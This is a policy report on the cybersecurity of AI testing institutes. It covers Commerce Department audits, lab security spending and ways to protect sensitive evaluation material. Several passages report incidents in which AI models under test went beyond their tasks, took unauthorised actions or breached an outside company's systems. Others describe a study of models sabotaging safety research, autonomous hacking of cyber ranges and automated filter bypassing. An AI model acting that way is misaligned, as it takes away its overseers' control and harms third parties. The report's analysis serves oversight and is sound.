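Data from the department as a whole was poor. The inspector general found that 55% of devices lacked data from scans for flaws or for new equipment. The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, which had about 30% of the department's devices, had not joined the programme because it wanted assurance that its data would be secure. CISA could see only about 45% of the department's equipment through automatic reports, half of what the government required. For a time, CISA's display wrongly showed that Commerce was scanning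 no machines for flaws, and staff corrected this only after the auditors pointed it out.

NIST had protected its own part of the programme well from outsiders. The auditors could reach the system from the internet only through permitted locations. With ordinary user accounts, however, they found ways to take over the virtual desktops people used to access it. NIST's recent improvements stopped them from going further. They reported 11 weaknesses, eight of critical or high severity.

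Poor record-keeping was a large part of the problem. When NIST replaced a network device, it accidentally gave users much wider internet access than intended. Managers said they had tested the change but had no record of the request, the tests or the approval. In another case, NIST couldn't tell who had changed a security setting because the system wasn't keeping the required logs. NIST had also marked a flaw as fixed after checking a single computer, and the auditors could still exploit it elsewhere.

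After a theft from CAISSI, the centre would need logs to tell an AI company which documents or accounts the intruder had reached. Without them, it might have to treat everything as stolen, and the company would have to decide whether to cancel every key and rewrite safeguards that the intruder may never have seen. The audit covered one NIST-run system and doesn't show that the centre's systems are also missing logs.

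The department agreed with every recommendation, and management was already working on the weaknesses, but progress across the department has been slow. The inspector general's *Top Management and Performance Challenges Facing the Department of Commerce* (2025) still lists cybersecurity as the biggest challenge. In fiscal 2024, the department scored 2 for both detecting and responding to attacks, on a five-point scale where 4 and 5 are the most mature levels. It had scored 3 for responding two years earlier. The department's central IT office had a 35% staffing shortfall, according to its own officials.

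The inspector general's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2026) still judged the department's cybersecurity programme ineffective overall, and warned that plans to streamline the department could make the programme harder to fund and staff. An institute that inherits a security service from its parent department is exposed to the parent's vacancies as well as its own vacancies and staff departures.

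### Fixing flaws that outsiders report

Commerce invites outside researchers to report flaws in its public websites. A contractor checks each report and passes it to the bureau responsible. The bureau fixes the flaw, and the contractor tests the fix. The inspector general's *Audit of the Department’s Vulnerability Reporting and Resolution Program* (2025) covered 71 flaws that the department had listed as resolved. Fourteen of them, or 20%, still existed. Five were exactly where the researcher had reported them, and nine were elsewhere on the same website.

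The contractor had wrongly approved the five failed repairs. The other nine cases showed a gap in responsibility. The contractor had to check only the reported location, while the department and its bureaus were responsible for searching the rest of the site. The bureau with the most cases had also made repairs only at the reported location.

The department missed its repair deadlines about 35% of the time from 2023 onwards. Repairs were getting faster, and took 25 days on average in the last quarter of 2024. But in 2024 the department was late for three of the five most serious flaws and only four of the 20 medium ones, though five cases are too few for a reliable rate. One critical flaw stayed open for 62 days when the limit was 15.

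The programme also left out some targets. Its list included 64 websites but omitted 22 others, and the auditors found more than 500 publicly reachable internet addresses with no associated website. The department replied that it had followed CISA's template, which lets agencies list particular sites. But CISA's directive required agencies to include all internet-accessible systems within two years.

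These findings concern public-facing systems, so they are weak evidence about a closed laboratory network. CAISSI would be exposed if it had an internet-facing login page or file transfer service that was missing from the department's list. A well-meaning researcher who found a flaw there would have no clear permission to test it, and criminals could still exploit it without permission.

### The backlog in NIST's vulnerability database

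NIST has run the National Vulnerability Database for more than 20 years, and its recent record with the database raises doubts about its capacity and planning. The database lists known flaws in software and hardware. NIST's analysts add details such as how severe each flaw is and which products it affects, which defenders use to decide what to patch first.

The National Vulnerability Database's backlog of unprocessed flaws grew from about 13,000 at the start of June 2024 to more than 27,000 by the end of 2025, according to the inspector general's *Evaluation of NIST's Management of the National Vulnerability Database* (2026). Nobody broke into the database, and its contents are public.

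A NIST contract for analysts lapsed in February 2024, and the work almost stopped. Managers had known since July 2022 that their contractor could not compete for the next contract, because a larger firm had bought the company and the work was reserved for small businesses. They did not sign a new contract until May, and the new analysts were not fully trained until November.

Funding also ran short at the same time. CISA had given NIST nearly $3.8 million for the database in fiscal 2023, about half of the database's total funding, but did not renew it the following year. The official in charge was unwilling to ask for more money, citing other priorities. NIST's leaders transferred extra funds more than a month after the work had stopped.

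NIST promised to clear the backlog by the end of September 2024. That would have meant processing about 6,200 flaws a month, but NIST has never processed more than 5,000. The auditors estimated that even a fully trained team working on nothing else could have processed only 5,300. NIST had no strategic plan for the database. It was also slow to use CISA's analysis of the same flaws, and the two agencies duplicated at least 21,000 pieces of work.

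NIST accepted the recommendations but argued that the evaluation was incomplete and neglected the database's legal and historical background. In April 2026 it stopped trying to analyse every flaw and began analysing only those that met new criteria. The change may be a sensible response to a growing workload, and it is also an admission that NIST no longer had the resources to maintain the old service.

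Like CAISSI, the database relied on outside staff and temporary money, and its 2023 budget of around $7.6 million was not far below the centre's $10 million. A lapse in a security monitoring contract would be worse than a lapse in the database's contract, because analysts can work through old flaws later but nobody can stop a theft that has already happened.

In The Record's *Inspector general finds NIST mistakes have made vulnerability database ineffective*, Michael Daniel, head of the Cyber Threat Alliance, an industry group that shares information on attacks, suggested moving the database to CISA. He said CISA was better suited to running a permanent operational service and that NIST had "significant resource shortfalls". The same reasoning could apply to round-the-clock monitoring. But NIST lost half the database's funding when CISA changed its mind, so relying on another agency also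 has risks.

### Britain's shared services

British departments have similar weaknesses. The National Audit Office, which examines public spending for Parliament, reported in *Government cyber resilience* (January 2025) that independent assessments of 58 critical government IT systems had found significant gaps in their defences. Departments also had at least 228 outdated systems, and the government didn't know how vulnerable these were. One in three cyber security posts across government was vacant or filled by temporary staff in 2023–24. Of the specialist security architects in post, who design defences, 70% were on temporary contracts.

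These figures cover central government as a whole and don't measure UK AISI's own security, but they suggest that a parent department may have few security specialists to spare. In January 2026 the government responded with a Government Cyber Action Plan, promising more than £210 million and a new central cyber unit. Nine or ten months later UK AISI moved to the Cabinet Office, so it had to work out which services its new parent would provide while those reforms were still under way.

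The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, is another useful partner for UK AISI. It advises organisations and helps with serious incidents, but it doesn't normally run a department's network. Its help was valuable after the July 2026 incident, which involved misbehaviour by models under test, not a break-in.

The AI Security Institute paused its riskiest cyber evaluations after the incident. On 1 October 2026, it announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* that it could resume most of its testing. It had tightened control of the agents' internet access, introduced real-time monitoring and reconsidered how it designs the tests. Several of its own teams had worked on the changes with NCSC support.

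The repair took about two months, even with expert help and a much larger staff than CAISSI's. It also had to happen inside the institute. A departmental monitoring team could have seen odd internet traffic, but it would have needed detailed knowledge of each test to recognise that an agent had gone beyond its task.

In January 2026 UK AISI had also issued a call for information on secure AI infrastructure. Governments use such calls to collect ideas from suppliers and researchers before deciding what to buy. The call shows that the institute was looking beyond ordinary office systems, but it is not evidence that the institute has since obtained a more secure facility.

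### Why detection has become more urgent

On 1 December 2026 UK AISI published results that make slow detection look much more dangerous. UK AISI tests hacking ability on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks built for attack practice. It built its recent ranges in consultation with the NCSC. The hardest, Zero Energy, imitates a well-defended company, and UK AISI did not deliberately leave a way into it.

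Two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, broke into the Zero Energy range without human help in every run they completed, according to the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 of 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in 11. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) attributes the missing run to an unrelated infrastructure fault. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. As recently as April, the institute had reported the first success by any model on a much easier range, which imitated a small, weakly defended company.

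GPT-6.2 Astra's runs cost a median of $168. The fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). RAND allows its weakest class of attacker $1,000, which would pay for five runs at the median cost.

Three conditions made the test easier than a real attack. UK AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, which a member of the public using GPT-6.2 Astra would face. No defenders were watching the network, whereas a real company might notice the attack and stop it. A setup error also gave the models more access at the start than the institute had intended.

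Those conditions are less reassuring for a testing institute than for most organisations, because anyone who stole a tester's account for an unguarded model could get the capability that UK AISI measured. The absence of defenders also resembles what the auditors found at BIS, where staff were on duty but noticed nothing for nine days, about 40 times as long as GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run. A single weeknight, from 5 p.m. to 9 a.m., is long enough for three such runs.

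The test shows that strong barriers may not give defenders as much time as they used to, so someone has to see the attack and respond within hours. It didn't measure how the models would have fared against an alert security team. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that the NCSC wants organisations to reassess their resilience now.

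### Whether anyone has broken into a testing institute

No break-in at CAISSI, UK AISI or any other government testing institute is publicly known, but there have been reported breaches at a parent department and other agencies. In July 2023 hackers based in China got into Commerce Department email accounts, including the commerce secretary's and some at BIS. In November 2026 hackers reportedly used an AI tool called ARTEX to enter an unclassified system belonging to the CIA and the office that oversees American intelligence. International Business Times UK's *CIA Hack Linked to AI Tool the FBI Warned About* (2026) reports that the FBI had warned about the tool 11 days before the breach became public. The breached agencies have far more money for security than any testing institute.

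The lack of known break-ins is mildly encouraging, because a stolen model or a large collection of jailbreaks might well have appeared online or in criminal use, and an AI company that learned of a theft would have reason to restrict access. But a spy would try to use the material quietly.

A break-in becomes public only if the defenders notice it and someone then discloses it. Suppose, for illustration, that defenders notice half of all break-ins and the institute or its parent discloses half of those. An institute that had suffered one break-in would then have a 75% chance of appearing to have had none.

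Federal agencies must tell Congress about major incidents, but they don't have to tell the public about every break-in. In January 2026 the inspector general finished an evaluation of the International Trade Administration, another Commerce bureau. The web page for *Evaluation of the International Trade Administration’s Cyber Incident Detection and Response* (2026) gives no findings because the department said the report was too sensitive to release. The bureau said it had acted on the problems the auditors identified. There may be good reasons for withholding the details, but outsiders can't tell whether the bureau did better than BIS.

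UK AISI's silence is somewhat more informative than CAISSI's, because UK AISI published an embarrassing account of its July incident within weeks, which shows that it is willing to disclose problems it knows about. But it had no real-time monitoring of its evaluations until this autumn, so it could have missed a theft and had nothing to disclose.

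## What frontier labs spend on security and how far the comparison holds

Frontier labs hold many of the same secrets as the testing institutes and have far more money to protect them, but they seldom publish what they spend. The public evidence consists of a few staff numbers, some job advertisements and a few accounts of labs delaying work for security reasons. Most of this evidence covers more than the protection of AI models.

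### Published staff numbers and payments

Microsoft has given the largest figure. Its *Securing our future* (April 2025) put the work done under the company's Secure Future Initiative at the equivalent of 34,000 engineers working full-time for 11 months, or about 31,000 person-years. The November 2025 edition gave the equivalent of 35,000 full-time engineers, and the July 2026 edition has no headcount.

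At $350,000 a post, the rate IFP used for CAISSI, 35,000 engineers would cost about $12 billion a year. That is more than 1,200 times CAISSI's budget, but it is a poor measure of the cost of protecting an AI model, because the same work also covers Windows, the Azure cloud and Microsoft's own offices. If 1% of the work went to AI models, which is only a guess, that would be 350 engineers. A company-wide total for Google or Meta would be just as hard to interpret, since both also protect products used by billions of people.

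Anthropic's numbers are more useful because AI models are nearly its whole business. In 2024 Anthropic wrote that about 8% of its employees worked in security-related areas and that it expected the share to grow. The company was much smaller then, and its October 2026 security goals don't give a newer figure, so the 8% is best treated as a historical figure.

In September 2026, Anthropic moved around 150 product engineers to its security, reliability and privacy teams after its AI agents took unauthorised actions during tests, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). Product teams stopped developing new features, and researchers who normally train models worked on safeguards and security. Each reassigned team had to meet security criteria before returning to its usual work. The 150 engineers were in addition to Anthropic's existing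 security staff and were about five times as many people as CAISSI employs.

| Company | Figure | Date | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Equivalent of 35,000 full-time engineers | November 2025 | The whole company and its products |
| Microsoft | $17 million in awards for reporting flaws | November 2025 | The whole company, over an unstated period |
| Anthropic | About 8% of employees | 2024 | Security-related work, broadly defined |
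| Anthropic | About 150 engineers reassigned | September 2026 | Security, reliability and privacy, temporarily |
| Anthropic | More than a month's delay in training a model | November 2026 | Protection of model weights |
| OpenAI | Two-week pause in some training | August 2026 | Keeping models under control during tests |

Only the month's delay is specifically about preventing model theft. Still, the $17 million Microsoft awarded to outside researchers is more than CAISSI's annual budget.

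### What a lab's security staff might cost

Advertised salaries allow a rough estimate of what Anthropic's 150 engineers cost. An advertisement for a security job at Anthropic offers a base salary of $320,000 to $405,000. OpenAI's *Security Preparedness Lead, Coding Agents* (2026) offers a similar range of $293,000 to $405,000. Multiplying the midpoint of Anthropic's range, $362,500, by IFP's multiplier of 1.8 gives an all-in cost of about $650,000 per post.

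If all 150 earned that and spent a full year on security, they would cost $98 million, nearly ten times CAISSI's budget and somewhat more than UK AISI's. That estimate is high because Anthropic meant the transfer to be temporary and the teams also worked on reliability and privacy. If the transfer lasted three months and a third of the work was security, the cost would fall to $8 million. Even then, this one emergency measure would have cost almost as much as CAISSI's entire annual budget.

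A second estimate uses the old 8% share, which gives 80 people in security-related work for every 1,000 employees. At the same rate, they would cost $52 million a year. A lab with 5,000 employees and the same share would spend about $260 million a year, not counting equipment.

Both estimates leave out company shares, which can be worth more than the salary at a successful lab, so the cost per person may be much higher. They also assume that product engineers earn about as much as security specialists. The multiplier comes from a government laboratory and may not suit a private company.

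Headcount is also becoming a worse measure of effort, because the labs use AI for work that people used to do. One of Anthropic's first automated security tools reads the design of a new project, compares it with a public catalogue of hacking methods and suggests protections. Microsoft has built a group of AI agents that examine a cloud service's code, logins and network together, and its engineers confirmed more than 90% of the agents' findings.

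Anthropic could afford far more than any of these estimates. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the company's stock-market filing, reports that it had revenue of $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and $131 billion on hand. Revenue at that rate equals CAISSI's annual budget every 80 minutes.

### Security projects and commitments

The labs describe their security work in more detail than they report what they spend on it. In May 2025 Anthropic introduced a stricter set of protections for its most capable models, called ASL-3, which includes more than 100 security controls. For example, two people must approve any access to the model weights, and the company limits how fast data can leave the systems that store them. Weights are very large files, so a low limit gives defenders time to notice a theft.

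Anthropic designed ASL-3 mainly against criminals and other non-state attackers. The company hopes to remain "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights", but writes that it can't guarantee any particular level of protection against future attackers. NBC Miami reported that in 2025 the company also planned to sweep its offices for hidden devices.

Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, a public list of goals, shows what the company still had to do in October 2026. Anthropic has a private list of security improvements and aims to complete "a strong majority" of them by July 2027. It also wants to have central records of all its critical AI development by January 2027, and to use AI to search them for spies, disloyal employees and misbehaving models. It recently added goals for the physical security of data centres because it is building its own.

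A more ambitious project tests how Anthropic's main work would run under extreme security, including networks with no outside connection. In May 2026 the company postponed the first phase from May to September so that the same people could work on basic improvements. It also doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years. By October it had prototypes running and planned to move some systems that run finished models into isolated environments. The project had focused mostly on measuring how much the restrictions slow people down, and had put little effort into corresponding physical security.

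So even a company with $131 billion had too few of the right people to do both projects at once. CAISSI faces the same choice with about 30 staff, and it can't move 150 engineers from other work when something goes wrong.

Job advertisements suggest how the labs divide the work. Anthropic's *Staff+ Software Security Engineer* describes a team that designs the login system for training computers, the encryption that protects weights and training data, and the rules for how engineers build software. OpenAI's *Global Detection and Response Lead* is a post for someone to run the company's detection of and response to attacks. At CAISI, one or two people might have to cover all of this, with whatever help NIST provides.

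OpenAI also hires outside experts to try to get past all of its defences, as a determined and well-funded attacker would. Anthropic has automated part of this kind of testing. Between April and September 2026 it paid outsiders to find ways round the filters that block help with biological weapons, then tested an automated system on the same eight questions against three generations of filters. The system matched or beat the best human entry in all 24 combinations of question and filter generation, and it took 24 to 48 hours, while the human contests took weeks to months. Those filters guard against misuse, not theft, but the result shows how valuable attack software like UK AISI's could be to a thief.

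These are mostly commitments a company can change. Anthropic (2026) describes its Responsible Scaling Policy, the source of the ASL levels, as voluntary, and rewrote it in February 2026. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (Anthropic, 2026), in force since July, relies on the public roadmap, regular risk reports and outside review.

### The price of RAND's higher security levels

RAND defined its five security levels by what an attacker can spend. Figures for what a defender must spend are much harder to find. In 2024, RAND wrote that adequate security would need investment "well beyond" what the labs seemed likely to make. It judged that SL5, the highest level, was not yet possible and expected that reaching it would take help from national security agencies.

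The labs are probably well short of that. In *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker estimated that most frontier labs were just finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, with the most advanced perhaps starting on parts of SL4. The speaker stressed that none of this was public, so the estimate is an informed guess. If it is right, an institute that copied a typical lab's defences would still be exposed to state hackers.

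In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo, who led the RAND report, proposes a national effort to reach SL5. The proposal treats this highest level as too large a task for a company alone. If that is right, CAISSI cannot realistically reach it on its own budget, whether that is $10 million or $100 million.

A narrower system may be feasible sooner. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* describes a data centre that only runs finished models, uses hardware that lets data pass in one direction, and keeps its parts strictly separate. RAND believes one could be built now with existing technology. It would be inconvenient to use because the software is fixed and both network connections and physical access are tightly limited. It would suit a classified test in which a model answers a fixed set of questions, but would be a poor fit for hacking tests where agents need changing tools and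 a network to explore.

According to *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, by the think tank IAPS, security features are simpler and cheaper to build into a new data centre than to add later, and some can only be included at the start. IAPS found that new AI data centres were not on track to withstand advanced state attackers.

For a lab, the most expensive part of better security may be the delay it causes. Anthropic postponed the first stage of training a new model by more than a month to strengthen its protection against weight theft, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026). The company disclosed the delay in the prospectus for its stock-market listing and warned investors that such measures might slow it relative to competitors. It didn't say how much money the delay cost. Its third-quarter revenue was about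 $5.6 billion a month, so if the delay eventually cost it 1% of one month's revenue, the loss would be about $56 million.

An institute loses much less from a delay than a frontier lab does, since it has no product to sell. But companies want test results before they release a model, and an institute that spent an extra month securing its systems might miss the chance to test that model.

### Leaks and failures at the labs

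Large budgets have not prevented basic mistakes. In March 2026, close to 3,000 of Anthropic's files were found in an unsecured store that anyone could search, according to *Anthropic's Two Security Incidents Confirmed a Held-Back Frontier Model Called Mythos*. One was a draft blog post about Mythos, a model Anthropic later withheld from the public. eWeek's *Leaked Anthropic AI Model Raises ‘Unprecedented’ Security Concerns* credits Fortune with identifying the files.

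The leaked files were connected to Anthropic's blog, which the company presumably guards far less closely than its models. They didn't include weights, and nobody had to hack anything to get them. A small institute could make the same mistake with a shared folder of test results, which would probably be more dangerous to leak than a blog post.

The failures that summer were more serious, although they involved models escaping from tests rather than theft by outsiders. Fortune (2026) reported that several OpenAI models breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during an internal test, and that OpenAI paused some training for two weeks. OpenAI also tightened network access and permissions across its research systems and paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety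 Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

Anthropic disclosed three incidents of its own in July. In one, an outside organisation's misconfigured test environment gave the model access to the internet. Anthropic told Axios that it paused some training environments to introduce real-time monitoring and strengthen the barriers around its models. UK AISI made much the same repairs after its incident, so Anthropic had left a similar gap in its monitoring despite having far more money.

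That is mildly reassuring for UK AISI, but money still makes a difference. Anthropic could respond by reassigning more engineers than UK AISI has employees. The main benefit of a large budget may be that a lab can do more in the weeks after it discovers a problem.

### Why an institute can spend less than a lab

Much of a lab's security spending protects things that an institute doesn't have. Labs hold customers' conversations and payment details, and have thousands of employees with laptops. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion. If protecting those computers added 0.1% to the bill, that would be $800 million over several years. An institute that tests a model over the internet pays nothing to protect them, because the model never leaves the lab's servers.

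Microsoft's progress report shows that much of its security work comes from the company's size. Microsoft has removed public access from more than 732,000 resources, such as storage accounts and servers, and shut down 1.4 million unused apps. CAISSI's staff could fit in one meeting room, and someone could probably list all its systems in a few days. Comparing the two security budgets in dollars would therefore make the centre look far more exposed than it is.

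Labs must also protect what they know about building models. RAND counts these algorithmic insights among the most valuable assets in AI. According to a later RAND report, the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance in language models halved about every eight months from 2012 to 2023. If that pace continued, a thief who stole 16 months of discoveries could train an equally good model with a quarter of the computing power. These insights are in the code, messages and memories of hundreds of researchers, so guarding them is expensive. UK AISI's researchers reportedly receive no information about how the top models are trained, in which case the institute doesn't need to pay to protect it.

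Fixed costs, by contrast, take a much larger share of a small institute's budget than of a lab's. To keep two people watching its network around the clock, a lab would need about ten employees, as CAISSI would. At $650,000 each, they would cost the lab about $6.5 million a year, which Anthropic took in as revenue in less than an hour in the third quarter. At government pay, the same coverage would take 20% to 36% of CAISSI's appropriation. A lab's network is much larger and may need many more people, but even 200 would cost $130 million a year, about 0.2% of Anthropic's annual revenue at its recent rate.

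A sensible comparison would include fixed costs and leave out those that grow with a lab's size. CAISSI needs an employee or contractor awake to respond to alarms at 3 a.m., but it doesn't need 732,000 fixes.

### The weakest holder of a secret

When two organisations hold the same secret, a thief can steal it from either one. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* applies this reasoning to the cloud companies that store Anthropic's models. However good Anthropic's security is, weights on a cloud company's machines are at most as safe as that company's security makes them. The post argues that Anthropic had promised to withstand corporate spies at those companies and probably couldn't. It concedes that the promise was a little ambiguous, and Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, added a note in response. Anthropic has since revised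 its policy, so the charge of a broken promise may be out of date, but the reasoning about shared secrets doesn't depend on that charge.

Suppose a lab has a 2% chance each year of losing a confidential document, and a testing institute with a copy has a 6% chance. If the two risks are independent, the chance that at least one copy gets out is 7.9%. Perfect security at the lab would reduce this only to 6%, while bringing the institute up to the lab's standard would reduce it to 4%. Improving the institute's security therefore does more good, and probably costs less.

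In practice attackers choose their targets, so a spy who learns that a document is easier to get from the institute than from the lab will concentrate on the institute. The lab's expensive defences then push attackers towards the institute, and its risk rises above 6%.

However, a small institute might be a harder target for some material than a frontier lab that spends a hundred times as much on security. A thief cares about the effort and risk of getting a secret, and a large lab has many ways in. The thief could offer a bribe or a fake job to any of its thousands of employees, but would have fewer people to approach at an institute where 30 people use a few well-maintained systems. The March leak at Anthropic also shows that a rich organisation can leave documents in the open.

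The argument also applies only to material that both organisations hold. If an institute has no copy, it can't be the weakest holder, and a lab reduces the risk whenever it shares less, but testers may then miss something.

### Which materials need a lab's level of protection

The institutes can usually ignore what labs spend on protecting model weights, because they don't appear to hold secret weights. If one of them accepted a copy, it would need protection comparable to the lab's for the machines holding it, including approval by two people and strict limits on outgoing data, because a stolen copy is just as useful wherever it came from. Guarding a few machines wouldn't require a lab's total budget, but CAISI's $10 million already has to pay for everything else, and the controls it inherited from NIST were not designed for this. A lab would therefore have good reason to refuse to hand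 over the weights.

The case is less clear for an account on a model without safeguards. The institute holds the key, so a thief who steals it from the institute can use the model without breaching the lab's defences, and the weakest-holder argument applies in full. But the lab still runs the model and can see every request, so its security staff can protect an account that the institute has lost. They could notice a login from an unfamiliar place or a sudden rise in use and close the account within minutes. How much this helps depends on what the lab watches. OpenAI, for example, had switched off its automatic bans for UK AISI's accounts in 2025.

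The comparison with labs matters most for documents that the lab and the institute both hold, such as a list of known weaknesses or a description of how safeguards work. Neither can recall a stolen copy, and the lab's only remedy is to change the safeguards, which may take weeks. An institute should therefore protect its copy at least as well as the lab does.

Some of the labs' best protections also work poorly for documents. If a model's weights take up one terabyte and a lab limits outgoing data to 10 megabytes a second, a thief would need almost 28 hours to copy the weights, and someone might well notice. Copying a two-megabyte report on how to defeat the model's safeguards would take a fifth of a second. To protect such reports, the institute has to rely on controlling who can open them, as does a lab with a hundred times the budget.

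## Ways to protect sensitive tests without a large budget

The cheapest way for an institute to protect sensitive material is to leave it with the AI company, or with an agency that already has guards, cleared staff and a classified network, so that the institute doesn't have to guard it. Some material will still end up at the institute, which can also protect it without a large budget.

### Holding less material

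The simplest way for an institute to hold less sensitive material is to test models through the company's interface and never accept secret weights. This saves money and space because the company runs and guards the machines. Both institutes already seem to work mostly this way.

Testers who have only an interface, however, can't retrain a model to see whether a dangerous ability returns, or examine its internal calculations, unless the company does this for them. They also see only what the company chooses to show. For UK AISI, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested whether four models would sabotage safety research. They had the full written reasoning of the three Anthropic models but not of OpenAI's GPT-5. Such reasoning can reveal that a model suspects it is being tested, so good behaviour by GPT-5 was harder to interpret.

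Deleting results early also limits what a thief can take. An institute that runs 20 evaluations a year will have 40 sets of transcripts after two years if it keeps everything, but about five at any time if it deletes each set after 90 days. However, nobody can then recheck an old result, and public records laws restrict what a government body may destroy. A reasonable compromise would be to keep the scores and a summary, and get permission to delete dangerous answers such as weapon recipes.

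METR, a small American non-profit that tests unreleased models for several frontier labs, limits access to the confidential information it holds. According to METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026), only the researchers working on a model's evaluation can query the model or read its answers. Everyone refers to the model by an animal codename, such as "playful-panda", and the team works from a secret copy of METR's code. METR also warns staff against easy mistakes, such as putting sensitive names in calendar entries, which appear on screens outside meeting rooms.

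These habits mostly require staff time. They would also suit CAISSI, which is too small to have a permanent team for every company and type of risk. The same four people could test one company's model in March and another's in May, closing the first set of accounts in between. However, the description of METR's practices comes from METR itself. Its outside certification, SOC 2 Type I, covers the design of its controls at a single point in time, not whether they keep working.

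### Testing on a company's premises

Evaluators can read a company's most sensitive documents at its offices, on company laptops, and leave without a copy. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed a broad version of this, mainly as a way to check on the labs. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for every frontier lab to give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" and compared them to the supervisors whom regulators place in some banks. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) made embedded evaluators one of five principles for a possible law.

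Anthropic has started doing this with METR, according to the company's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the company gave the six evaluators equipment and a workspace.

The first published result suggests a short visit is affordable. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic studying how much AI was speeding up the company's research, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). At IFP's rate of $350,000 a year per post, this would cost about $185,000, or under 2% of CAISSI's budget. One such visit a year to each of the five companies CAISSI has agreements with would cost about $925,000. A permanent team of six at a single company would cost $2.1 million a year and take up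 about a fifth of CAISSI's staff.

Anthropic keeps considerable control over what the evaluators can publish. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reported that Anthropic can't veto METR's conclusions but can remove the evidence behind them. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could disclose the redactions and say whether its findings depended on the missing material. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models. Redactions might matter less to a government institute, which could brief officials privately on evidence it couldn't publish.

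*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is not, because it has too few staff, its employees are too close to Anthropic's, and Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. METR itself discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies. It is funded by donations and took no payment from Anthropic for the assessment, though it accepted free use of the company's models.

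The point about authority is the strongest, and it applies to government institutes too. Bank supervisors have legal authority, while CAISSI and UK AISI depend on invitations. Civil servants would at least have an employer with no stake in the lab, but several senior testers used to work for the companies they would be visiting.

The evaluators Anthropic has named so far are METR, the non-profit SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, none of which is a government body. Other labs have allowed less extensive access. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR thanks Google, Meta and OpenAI as well as Anthropic for more direct access to non-public information than in earlier outside evaluations.

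Private evaluators may soon have much more money than the public institutes. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in this kind of work, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). That averages at least $200 million a year each, or 20 times CAISSI's annual budget. CAISSI might also have to compete with these evaluators for staff. Anthropic concedes that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators may see or how they should report, and no settled way to fund them.

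### Borrowing classified networks and cleared staff

Some tests are too sensitive for an ordinary office, and CAISSI would struggle to build and staff a classified facility of its own. The NSA already has secure rooms, classified networks and people with clearances. President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave the NSA and other agencies much of the work on models' hacking abilities:

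| Task | Who is responsible | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Classified tests of AI models' hacking abilities | Treasury, NSA and CISA, consulting NIST's director and others | 1 August |
| Deciding which models are "covered frontier models" | The NSA's director, consulting others | None stated |
| A voluntary scheme for early government access to those models | Treasury, NSA and CISA, consulting NIST's director and others | 1 August |
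| A clearinghouse to coordinate finding and fixing software flaws | Treasury, consulting NSA, CISA and the National Cyber Director | 2 July |
| More AI defence tools for federal agencies | CISA | 2 July |
| Wider hiring of cyber security specialists | Office of Personnel Management | 1 August |

Under the order's voluntary scheme, companies could give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. Access would come with conditions on confidentiality, cyber security and insider risk. The order doesn't name CAISSI, whose only formal route into this work is through NIST's director. It also provides no money, and agencies have to carry it out with whatever Congress has appropriated.

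Using the NSA's facilities would relieve CAISSI's shortages of money, vetted people and secure rooms. But the order's classified tests cover only hacking, so tests of whether AI models can help with biological or chemical weapons would need another host. The Energy Department is a plausible one. Transformer notes that it has national security resources and a supercomputing agreement with AI companies.

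The main drawback of having intelligence agencies run tests is reduced openness. Outside researchers may never see the method or the result, and companies may see only part of either. Some companies may also hesitate to show their unpatched flaws to the NSA, because it breaks into foreign networks as well as defending American ones.

CAISSI stopped publishing assessments within weeks of the order. US senator Budd (2026) wrote to two White House officials on 26 June, asking them to let the centre work alongside the NSA and to allow publication where possible. He argued that open findings help other researchers, and cited CAISSI reports that had warned American businesses away from the Chinese company DeepSeek's models because of security weaknesses. ABC News reported that Congress began asking in August about the halt. Stopping publication doesn't reduce what the centre has to guard, because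 the transcripts and jailbreaks are still on its systems.

In October Trump added another body, the Super Intelligence Force. The director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission lead it (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). Geller (2026) reported in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* that CISA was absent from the project, although the June order had given CISA a part in most of the order's tasks.

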